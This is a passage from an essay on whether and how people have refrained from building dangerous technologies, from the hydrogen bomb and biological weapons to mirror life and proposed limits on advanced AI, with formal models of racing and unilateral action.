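Galison and Bernstein show that only Teller was consistent among the leading scientists, though people often describe the dispute as one between his camp and Oppenheimer's. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the hydrogen bomb during the war and opposed it on moral grounds late in 1945. By 1947 both backed work on it again, but in October 1949 they opposed it once more. Conant supported it for most of the 1940s, despite serious doubts, before writing that nobody should ever produce it. Lawrence joined Oppenheimer and Fermi in opposing it in 1945 but campaigned for it in 1949.

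These reversals make it hard to treat the 1949 report as a discovery about right and wrong. The scientists had known since 1942 that a hydrogen bomb would have no upper limit, so they learned nothing new about its destructive power that October. Some of the change is easy to defend, because studying an uncertain idea slowly differs from racing to build it, and nobody had proposed a crash programme before. But that does not fully explain Oppenheimer's change. On 21 October 1949 he was still writing that it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and nine days later he signed a statement against any development at all. Bundy suspects that he hardened his position partly out of disgust at the lobbying by Teller, Lawrence and Strauss.

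Oppenheimer changed his mind again after Teller and Ulam found a design that would work. He explained why in 1954, at a hearing on his security clearance, which he lost. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges against him. "When you see something that is technically sweet," he testified, "you go ahead and do it", and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He said the atomic bomb had happened that way. He also doubted that the committee's report would have had the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they knew by early 1951. Three days later he said that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

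If the Super was wrong because it might become a weapon of genocide, a better design should have strengthened the case against it. Oppenheimer's testimony therefore suggests that the committee's moral objection was easier to hold while the bomb looked clumsy and might never work. A more charitable explanation is that in 1949 the scientists could hope the Russians would fail if nobody showed them the way, but by 1951 the design was so obviously good that the Russians might find it too, so the Americans had less to gain by not building it. Oppenheimer was also defending himself before a hostile panel and had good reason to play down his opposition. But his account is believable, because scientific curiosity had also kept many of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos.

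### Restraint with and without conditions

The evidence supports the majority's claim that the United States could safely have refrained even if the Soviet Union did not, but it gives little support to their hope that the Soviet Union would follow its example. Unconditional restraint was likely to achieve a delay of a few years at most. Those years might have been valuable, since Stalin died in March 1953, but nobody in 1949 could have counted on his death.

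Henry Smyth, one of the three commissioners who opposed the Super, suggested a more flexible kind of unconditional restraint. He wanted the President to decide against building it, offer new talks, and review the decision early if they failed. He did not want to make the American decision depend on any particular Soviet act, or to negotiate under the threat of a new bomb. He pointed out that a decision not to build is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. York's dates suggest he was right that the country had time for this approach.

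We know much less about conditional restraint, because nobody tried it. Sakharov's account makes it likely that Stalin would have refused a test ban. But the Americans would have lost only a few months by asking, and they would have learned something about Soviet intentions, which Truman had to guess. So someone who thinks the United States had to build the bomb if the Soviet Union did can still criticise Truman for not finding out whether the Soviets would agree to stop.

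Both annexes assumed that the United States would keep its atomic bombs and could use them to retaliate. The scientists were asking a country that already had a powerful deterrent to do without a bigger one. If the United States had not had atomic bombs in 1949, York's argument that it could safely wait would have failed, and so would the committee's answer to the Joint Chiefs.

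## When technologies have been left unbuilt

Telling people they have a duty not to build something would be of little use if nobody could ever refrain. Truman's government rejected restraint on the hydrogen bomb without trying it, so its decision doesn't show whether restraint can work. Other governments, and sometimes scientists acting on their own, have held back. They haven't refuted the technological completion conjecture, because somebody may yet build what they gave up, but their decisions give some idea of how long restraint can last and why it fails.

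### How common is restraint?

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment" of dangerous new technologies. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, searched history for evidence that relinquishment was realistic, and outlined his findings in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). In an online comment, Maas said he had listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more study.

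Some technologies were delayed without anyone choosing to delay them. Before the flying shuttle was introduced in 1733, weavers had worked without it for about 5,000 years, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Other technologies were deliberately left unbuilt. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a plan to use radioactive material as a weapon, and Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

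Maas also says that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they began or considered. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea, 17 that launched a programme and 10 that acquired weapons they could deliver. So 14 countries stopped at exploring, and seven launched a programme but never got a weapon. Some of those seven had little choice. War and inspectors ended Iraq's programme, for example. Of the ten countries that acquired the bomb, only South Africa later gave it up.

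Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because a technology that nobody built leaves little trace. The only record of a cancelled weapon may be a footnote or a secret file. When people do hear of such a weapon, they tend to assume that it would never have worked and that, if it could have worked, the government would have raced to build it.

This bias is real, but secrecy can also hide failures of restraint. South Africa secretly had nuclear weapons for more than ten years, and the Soviet Union concealed a huge biological weapons programme for even longer. Someone counting unbuilt technologies in 1985 would have wrongly included both countries' weapons.

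### Sweden puts off a decision

Sweden came closer to building a nuclear bomb than most countries that abandoned the attempt. According to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019), Sweden's military leaders asked for a study of the bomb within weeks of Hiroshima. From 1949 the state nuclear company planned its civilian reactors so that they could also make plutonium for weapons. By 1955 the defence research agency believed that Sweden could build a bomb once it had the plutonium, and the agency's scientists designed a programme to produce 100 small bombs, mainly for use against an invading army.

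Tage Erlander, Sweden's prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first wanted nuclear weapons. But his party was divided, and in 1956 he persuaded its leaders to postpone the decision. He argued that Sweden didn't yet know enough about making a bomb and shouldn't complicate the disarmament talks between the superpowers. The government postponed it again in 1958, and a party committee recommended further delay the next year. Meanwhile, scientists kept studying bomb design under the name of "protection research", which was officially about defending the country against nuclear attack.

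Opponents used the delay to organise. The women's federation of Erlander's own party led the campaign, and churches, trade unions and peace groups joined it. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes wanted the bomb and 36 percent did not. By 1965, 17 percent wanted it and 69 percent were against.

Moral opposition was only part of the reason for this change. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the money for nuclear weapons, while the air force worried about paying for its new fighter. The United States cut the price of enriched uranium for buyers who promised not to use it for weapons, which made the reactors that Sweden had planned to produce its plutonium too expensive to run. Swedish commanders also came to believe that the Americans would defend Sweden. Wennstrom writes in The Spectator that the Americans promised to do so, but Jonter found no evidence that Washington ever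 told the Swedish government it intended to help. By 1961 Erlander himself thought that a bomb would make Sweden less safe.

Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968 and has had no nuclear weapons programme since. At the time it lacked a plant for extracting plutonium and a supply of heavy water for its reactors, but Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, judges that it could have produced weapons within a few years. Prime Minister Tage Erlander never had to persuade the public to give up nuclear weapons, because he put off the decision on whether to build them until most people no longer wanted them.

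### South Africa destroys its bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. The programme produced six bombs. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee in charge of dismantling them, puts the programme's total cost at less than 680 million rand, or about 200 million dollars. The government planned to keep the bombs secret unless an enemy threatened its territory. It would then tell countries such as the United States in confidence, and finally test a bomb underground if nobody came to its aid. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs destroyed in February 1990 and told parliament about them three years later.

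According to Stumpf, South Africa dismantled its bombs because the threat had gone. Cuba had agreed to withdraw its 50,000 soldiers from Angola, the Cold War was ending, and a secret arsenal would get in the way of better relations with other countries. Babbage (2004), in *White Elephants*, doubts that these reasons were enough, because the bombs cost little to keep and few people knew about them. She thinks the apartheid government mainly wanted to stop a future African National Congress (ANC) government from inheriting them.

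The timing fits her theory, because de Klerk legalised the ANC and released Nelson Mandela in the same month that he ordered the dismantling. But it fits Stumpf's account too, since a government that had decided to end apartheid could at last hope to end its isolation. In both accounts, de Klerk acted for reasons other than a belief that nuclear weapons were wrong.

Stumpf also thinks that outside pressure backfired. When the United States refused to deliver reactor fuel that South Africa had already paid for, it lost what little influence it had and strengthened the case for a bomb. American policy worked better in Sweden, where the fuel was cheap and came with conditions.

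Neither country's weapons could have destroyed humanity's future. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each South African bomb had the power of 10,000 to 18,000 tons of TNT, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. These two cases therefore show that a government can give up a very powerful weapon, but not that it will do so for the sake of humanity's future.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon came closer to giving that reason. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, even those meant only to make people ill, and do only defensive research, such as work on immunisation. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might affect the health of future generations. He added that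 mankind already held too many of "the seeds of its own destruction".

The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes more ordinary pressures on Nixon to end the biological weapons programme. The Vietnam War had increased public criticism of it, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had given Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies showing that biological weapons were very risky and of limited use. The United States could already destroy any enemy with nuclear weapons, so it gave up very little. Nixon's moral reasons may have been sincere, but they did not have to outweigh a strong military case for keeping the weapons.

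According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its opposition. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It bans them from developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling the weapons. The British draft had also banned research and provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

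At the end of 1971, as the Biological Weapons Convention was taking shape, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. It had 40 to 50 facilities, including reserve factories that could have begun producing thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government attributed the deaths to contaminated meat.

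A foolish American deception could have provoked the Soviet Union to break the treaty. After 1969 a double agent went on feeding the Soviets false reports that the United States was secretly continuing its programme, until officials in Washington stopped the operation in 1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that these reports did not affect the decision. The Soviet Union had not needed a rival's example to start its own programme in 1928, when no other country had one.

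The West had firm evidence of the programme only after the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then raised it with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times in little over a year, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it. Talks on letting foreign inspectors into the military laboratories broke down in 1996, and three of these laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

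The United States maintained its restraint despite all this, and it's not clear that it was any worse off. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union could deliver these weapons to American territory beyond Alaska, and an attack would have risked nuclear retaliation. York similarly argued that the United States could safely have delayed the hydrogen bomb even if the Soviets did not. But the likely targets of the weapons Leitenberg studied were in Europe and China, whose people had no say in the American decision.

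The convention still has no inspectors. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a meeting of the convention's members in December that it also lacks a permanent body to follow scientific developments.

### The scientists' pause

In 1974, scientists agreed to pause some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. In 1971, Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. Other researchers soon found easier ways to make recombinant DNA.

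In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They still ruled out a few experiments, including some with DNA from very dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the US government issued rules based on their advice, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared dangers did not appear.

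The scientists were worried about safety, but they also wanted to keep politicians from writing the rules for them. Political intervention was a realistic fear, since in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months.

These scientists gave up something they badly wanted, unlike the American generals who lost their germ weapons. By 1982 companies were selling insulin made by altered bacteria. In the race to produce it, a San Francisco team broke the rules in 1977 by using a piece of bacterial DNA that the government had not yet approved. The team then destroyed the results.

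Scientists probably kept to the pause because it was short, came with a plan for ending it, and covered a small field in which most of them depended on a few public funders. It ended after seven months and did not become a permanent ban, which Bostrom fears may happen with a short moratorium. The pause is good evidence that scientists can delay valuable work, but not that they would abandon it permanently.

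### Cloned and edited babies

After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, most countries condemned or banned the cloning of human babies. A religious group claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered evidence. No cloned baby has been confirmed since, even though Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys by a similar method in 2018.

Sandberg thinks the ban on human cloning succeeded simply because very few people want a clone. Cloning was also dangerous and inefficient. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few parents would accept those odds with a child. But demand is also low partly for moral reasons. Many people find the idea of genetically copying a person repellent, and a doctor who tried it would be disgraced.

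People have more use for heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA so that the resulting person and their descendants carry the change. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy until it was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Three years later the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later.

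The experiment did not meet a medical need. The twins' father had HIV, but doctors already had a reliable way to prevent a father from passing it on. Several American scientists had heard of He's plans and did not stop him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

His case shows that one person can break a restriction that nearly everyone else accepts, and that punishment and disgrace can discourage others from following. No other scientist has announced the birth of an edited child since, although there are other reasons for this. Editing can cause unintended changes, and most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can have doctors screen their embryos instead. Demand may be growing, though. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about 30 million dollars to find out whether embryo editing could be made safe.

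### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins, for example, are made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed.

The scientists fear mirror bacteria because the natural controls on ordinary bacteria might not work on them. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and most predators could not digest it. It could still grow on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. If it spread in the wild, it might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world.

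Nobody could build a mirror bacterium in 2024, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They didn't want anyone to build one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who stopped that work.

Of all these cases, mirror life is the clearest example of people refraining because of the danger to everyone. The scientists have given up an interesting project but few practical benefits so far, because chemists can make mirror molecules for use as drugs without a living mirror cell.

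How much useful research scientists give up by not building mirror life depends on where they draw the line. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image copy of the machinery cells use to build proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce but also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that the distant danger of mirror organisms was no reason to stop research on mirror molecules. That year a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock, complained that countries still had no plan for dealing with the risk. For now restraint depends on scientists and their funders, who have kept it up for only two years.

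### Was it just lack of interest?

A sceptic can say that people usually leave a technology unbuilt because they don't much want it, so most of these cases don't show restraint. Several of Maas's examples are open to this objection. One is an American project to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Air Force did launch the needles in 1963, and lost interest mainly because communications satellites did the job better. Maas also says that electric cars declined after 1900 because drivers thought petrol cars more masculine, but petrol cars could also go much further without stopping.

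AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* applies a stricter test, looking for technologies that people had a large incentive to pursue but gave up because of possible harm to others or ethical concerns. By October 2023, AI Impacts had investigated three cases in which it thought this had happened: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also listed plausible cases it had not investigated, including weapons and the genetic engineering of humans.

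These three cases are good evidence that people sometimes resist technologies worth a great deal of money. But they also make restraint harder to defend. AI Impacts estimates that avoiding deliberate infection trials during the Covid-19 pandemic led to between 100,000 and a million additional deaths. If that is right, people gave up something valuable for ethical reasons and made a terrible mistake, and defenders of progress would say that caution often leads to such mistakes.

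One country's restraint may also do nothing to slow a technology elsewhere. Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons meant one fewer nuclear power than there might have been, but it did not shrink the American or Soviet arsenals.

The sceptic is right that people have rarely refrained when it meant a great sacrifice. But demand for a technology can change, and moral arguments can help change it. In 1957 most Swedes who had an opinion wanted the bomb, but by 1965 opponents outnumbered supporters four to one. Anyone who looked only at 1965 might conclude that Sweden had never been interested. Cost and American pressure also mattered, and nobody can say how much each factor contributed. In most of these cases a moral objection seems to have succeeded because practical reasons supported it, or at least were too weak to defeat it.

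### When bans work

Sandberg compared successful and unsuccessful attempts to restrict technology and found that a ban is more likely to succeed when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities or has an obvious use, when few people want it, and when one body can make and enforce the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply in small facilities, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many different groups are involved.

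The next table applies these conditions to the cases above.

| Technology | Large, visible facilities | Weak demand | One point of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in Sweden | Yes | Not at first, but later | Yes, the government |
| Biological weapons | Mostly no | In the United States, but not in the Soviet Union | No |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | No | No | Nearly, since a few public bodies paid for most of the work |
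| Human cloning | No | Yes | No |
| Heritable gene editing | No | Mostly, so far | No |
| Mirror bacteria | Not clear, since nobody knows how to build one | Yes | No, but few laboratories could try |

Weak demand seems to matter most. Demand was weak wherever restraint has lasted for decades, while the scientists of 1974, who badly wanted to continue, stopped for only seven months. But the argument becomes circular if the fact that nobody built something is treated as proof that nobody wanted it. Sandberg also drew his conditions from past cases, so the fact that they explain similar cases is only weak evidence for them.

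He warns that none of the bans he studied was completely effective. This matters little for cloning, because one cloned child would not endanger anyone else, but a single violation of a ban on creating a virus that could kill billions of people might be enough to cause those deaths.

Engineered pathogens meet two of the conditions poorly. Inspectors could easily miss a small team working with viruses in an ordinary-looking laboratory, and thousands of laboratories in many countries have some of the necessary skills. Guterres warned that AI and advances in biotechnology are making those skills, and the materials, easier to obtain. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) adds that the threats now extend to agriculture and military equipment, so inspectors would have more to look for.

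There is less demand for dangerous pathogens, because a government gains little from a contagious virus that would also kill its own people. Yet the Soviet Union spent two decades developing biological weapons in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, and a few individuals may want mass death for its own sake. Some scientists also want to make viruses more dangerous to study how to stop them. Public funders can restrict this research, as the US government did when it paused funding for some work on influenza and coronaviruses from 2014 to 2017. The closest thing to a single point of control is the fairly small group of companies that make DNA to order, which can refuse to supply dangerous sequences. That would stop many amateurs, but not a government that makes its own DNA.

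Advanced AI meets the condition about facilities much better, at least while companies are training their largest models. Training takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. These data centres are hard to hide, as are the uranium plants that nuclear programmes need. But once a company has trained a model, anyone who gets hold of the files can copy them. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad and largely failed, because people could easily carry code across borders. Cheaper training methods could also make the facilities smaller.

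AI clearly fails the condition about demand. Maas observes that governments found it easier to drop technologies that needed many years of work before they were of any use. AI companies can sell their systems at every stage of development, and businesses, armies and hospitals all want them. Maas also thinks that public aversion to a technology and control by a single institution helped past restraint, and that both are weaker or missing for AI. Several companies in at least two rival countries are developing the most advanced systems, and a company that pauses, as some have recently done, can't make the others pause too.

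Sandberg notes that research and business are easier to restrain than a technology itself, because most scientists and companies work openly and want to stay within the law. A limit on the largest training runs would therefore be more likely to hold than a general ban on AI. Those runs are the most visible stage of the work and the one the fewest organisations can carry out, and people could keep using most of the systems they already have. But the United States and China would both have to enforce the limit, and each would have to believe that the other was doing so.

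## Who is bound when others may not refrain

Hardly anyone who could build a dangerous technology can stop everyone else from building it. A chemist who refuses a job can't close the laboratory, a company that drops a project may see its rivals carry on, and a government can enforce a ban only on its own territory. So even people who accept the restraint argument need to know what their duty is when others may go ahead.

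### Three duties

Those who could build such a technology might have a duty to refrain whatever anyone else does. They might instead have a duty to refrain only if their rivals do. Or they might have a duty to help create an agreement under which everyone refrains.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for making restraint conditional on other people's restraint. He argued that a man who kept his promises when nobody else did would make himself prey to others. But he also held that everyone ought to seek peace as long as there is hope of getting it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that people have a duty to help set up just institutions where none exist, at least if this doesn't burden them too much. On both views, people may be excused from disarming if a rival refuses to, but they should still try to reach an agreement.

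Which duty applies depends on the consequences of refusing. A contagious virus is almost useless for deterrence, so a government should refuse to build one even if its enemy has one. A careful team whose refusal would leave the work to a careless one may have only a conditional duty. The hydrogen bomb falls between these cases, because York's dates suggest that the United States could safely have refrained alone for a few years, though perhaps not for ever.

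Conditional restraint is easy to abuse, since saying "we would stop if they did" requires no action. Two rivals can both say this sincerely and still build. Anyone who relies on the condition should therefore spell out what agreement they would accept, propose it, and let the other side check that they are keeping it. Fermi and Rabi's pledge of 1949 was an attempt to do this.

Scientists, companies and states can do different things to restrain a technology. A scientist can refuse to take part, persuade colleagues and warn the public, but can't sign a treaty. A company can delay its own products and ask the government to restrict its rivals. A state can impose one rule on all its companies and negotiate with other states.

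Humanity as a whole has no rivals, so any duty it has must be unconditional. But nobody acts for all of humanity, so in practice its duty falls on those who could bring about an agreement to refrain, above all the governments of the most powerful states.

### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. The model also applies to other technologies that greatly reward whoever finishes first.

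Each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

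Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

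*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows only its own skill, and if every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a race in which *µ* is 1, so a team can make up for even the largest difference in skill by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
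|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. For example, if the relative importance of skill (*µ*) is 5 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. This is because only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

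The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. A team that knows it is weak can see that it will win only by skimping on safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to do the same to stay ahead.

A team can make disaster less likely by refusing to build a technology, even when someone else is certain to build it, because the remaining teams have less reason to hurry. This weakens the excuse that someone will build it anyway. In the model, if one of five bitter rivals who know nothing about each other's skill leaves the race, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 75 percent. If one of two leaves, the other has nobody to beat and can take every precaution. However, the model assumes that the teams differ only in skill. If the team that leaves cares far more about safety than the rest, the race could become more dangerous.

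In the model, teams become careless when they know how skilled they and their rivals are. An agreement would require rivals to check on each other, but inspectors could report on a team's precautions without revealing how close it is to finishing. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make trust harder to build, and they suggest that rival teams merge or work on joint projects.

### When everyone means well

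People can build something disastrous without wanting to beat anyone. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose *N* people could each carry out a harmful project, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

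1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If five people each independently have a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to build a dangerous technology, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 percent. With twenty people it is about 88 percent. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that people acting for the common good in this situation should make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. They call this norm the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

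The first is to share evidence and arguments before anyone acts. The second is for each person to estimate the project's value on the assumption that everyone else thinks it is bad, because that person's decision matters only in that case. In one example, where judgments are typically off by about one unit of value, a person should go ahead only if the project seems worth at least 0.54 units when one other person could act, or at least 1 unit when three others could.

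The third way is to defer to the group, for example by obeying the law or holding a vote. If five people each have a 10 percent chance of error, a majority will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would cut the chance of a mistake from 41 percent to 10 percent.

These figures depend on the errors being independent. If all five people rely on the same flawed safety report, the chance that someone goes ahead may be only 10 percent, but a vote won't lower it.

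Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might not have made history go better, because much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, who leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War in 1971, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this its main objection to the principle. People may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who did harm, but the objection is still a good one against applying the principle everywhere. It is much weaker against applying the principle to technologies that could end humanity's future, because no past maverick could have killed everyone by being wrong.

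Who gets a vote also matters. If only people who can build the technology vote, the result may lean towards building, since some people never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that everyone affected might deserve a say, but they don't settle the question. They also apply the principle to people who can block an action. A government that could wreck a treaty by itself should hesitate if nearly every other government thinks the treaty is wise.

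### Joy and Dyson

In a 2000 essay in *Wired*, Bill Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines out of individual molecules). He thought that small groups might one day build these technologies with little more than knowledge, which they could not do with nuclear weapons, and that some of the products could copy themselves. He therefore called for relinquishment, meaning that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He proposed that inspectors check whether laboratories and companies complied, and that scientists swear an oath like the Hippocratic oath and refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction.

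The physicist Freeman Dyson replied to Joy in The New York Review of Books in 2003. He agreed that biotechnology was dangerous, but thought Joy had overlooked how well biologists had already controlled it, through the pause of 1974 and the campaign against biological weapons. He also quoted John Milton, who argued in 1644 against licensing books before publication. Milton thought that censors who tried to remove sin would remove just as much virtue. Dyson feared that bans on dangerous research would likewise prevent good discoveries, and that no one would ever know what those discoveries were.

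Milton's comparison is weaker for engineered germs than for books, because readers can answer a bad book with a better one, but argument can't stop an epidemic. In Dyson's favourite example, biologists in 1974 paused particular experiments until they had worked out precautions. That is also restraint, so he and Joy disagree mainly about how far restraint should go. Joy wanted people to give up whole areas of knowledge for good.

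Joy's proposal would also be very hard to enforce if small groups can develop the technologies with little more than knowledge.

### Protection first

People who can't stop others from building a dangerous technology can still work on protection against it. This is the protective half of differential technology development, a strategy that Bostrom proposed in 2002 and Sandberg favours.

In the example of the self-spreading cattle vaccine, a five-year delay lowered the total risk only from 4.9 to 4.4 percent. If other scientists found the protective drug in 25 years instead of 50, the risk would fall to 2.5 percent even with the vaccine released today. They could look for it without anybody's permission and without losing a race.

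Some dangers have no good protection. After 80 years, nobody has found a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. Protection can also make an attack more tempting. If a country believed its missile defences could stop the weakened retaliation that would follow a first strike, it might be more willing to launch one. This is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences in 1972.

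### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will eventually draw a black ball, and it will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world is governed very differently. At present, police can't reliably prevent crimes, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and among billions of people some would always be willing to use a terrible weapon.

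Suppose anyone could make a bomb in their kitchen powerful enough to destroy a city. Even if only one person in ten million wanted to destroy one, that would be 800 people. Telling them they had a duty to refrain would not stop them, and neither would a treaty between governments.

Bostrom describes one system that might stop them. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers would intervene before anyone finished a bomb. He doesn't recommend building this system now and acknowledges that governments could abuse it terribly. But he claims that if people ever drew a black ball of this kind, something like this system might be the only way to survive.

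A government that could see and hear everybody could itself destroy humanity's future. It would be very hard to overthrow, and a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a world government would make lasting totalitarian rule more likely, because no free countries would remain to show its subjects another way to live. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty this century. Even if worldwide surveillance removed all of that risk, it would make existential catastrophe more likely overall if it had more than a one in thirty chance of leading to permanent tyranny.

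The restraint argument therefore covers universal surveillance too. Before building it, people would need good evidence that a technology that would by default destroy civilization was coming, and that milder measures would not be enough. Governments can already monitor materials instead of people, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

### Prohibiting, pausing or pacing AI

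In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. It would therefore be a conditional delay, not relinquishment. The second condition partly meets Häggström's demand for consent. The statement avoids the problem of replaceability because it doesn't call on any one company to stop first, but it doesn't specify who would enforce a ban or how.

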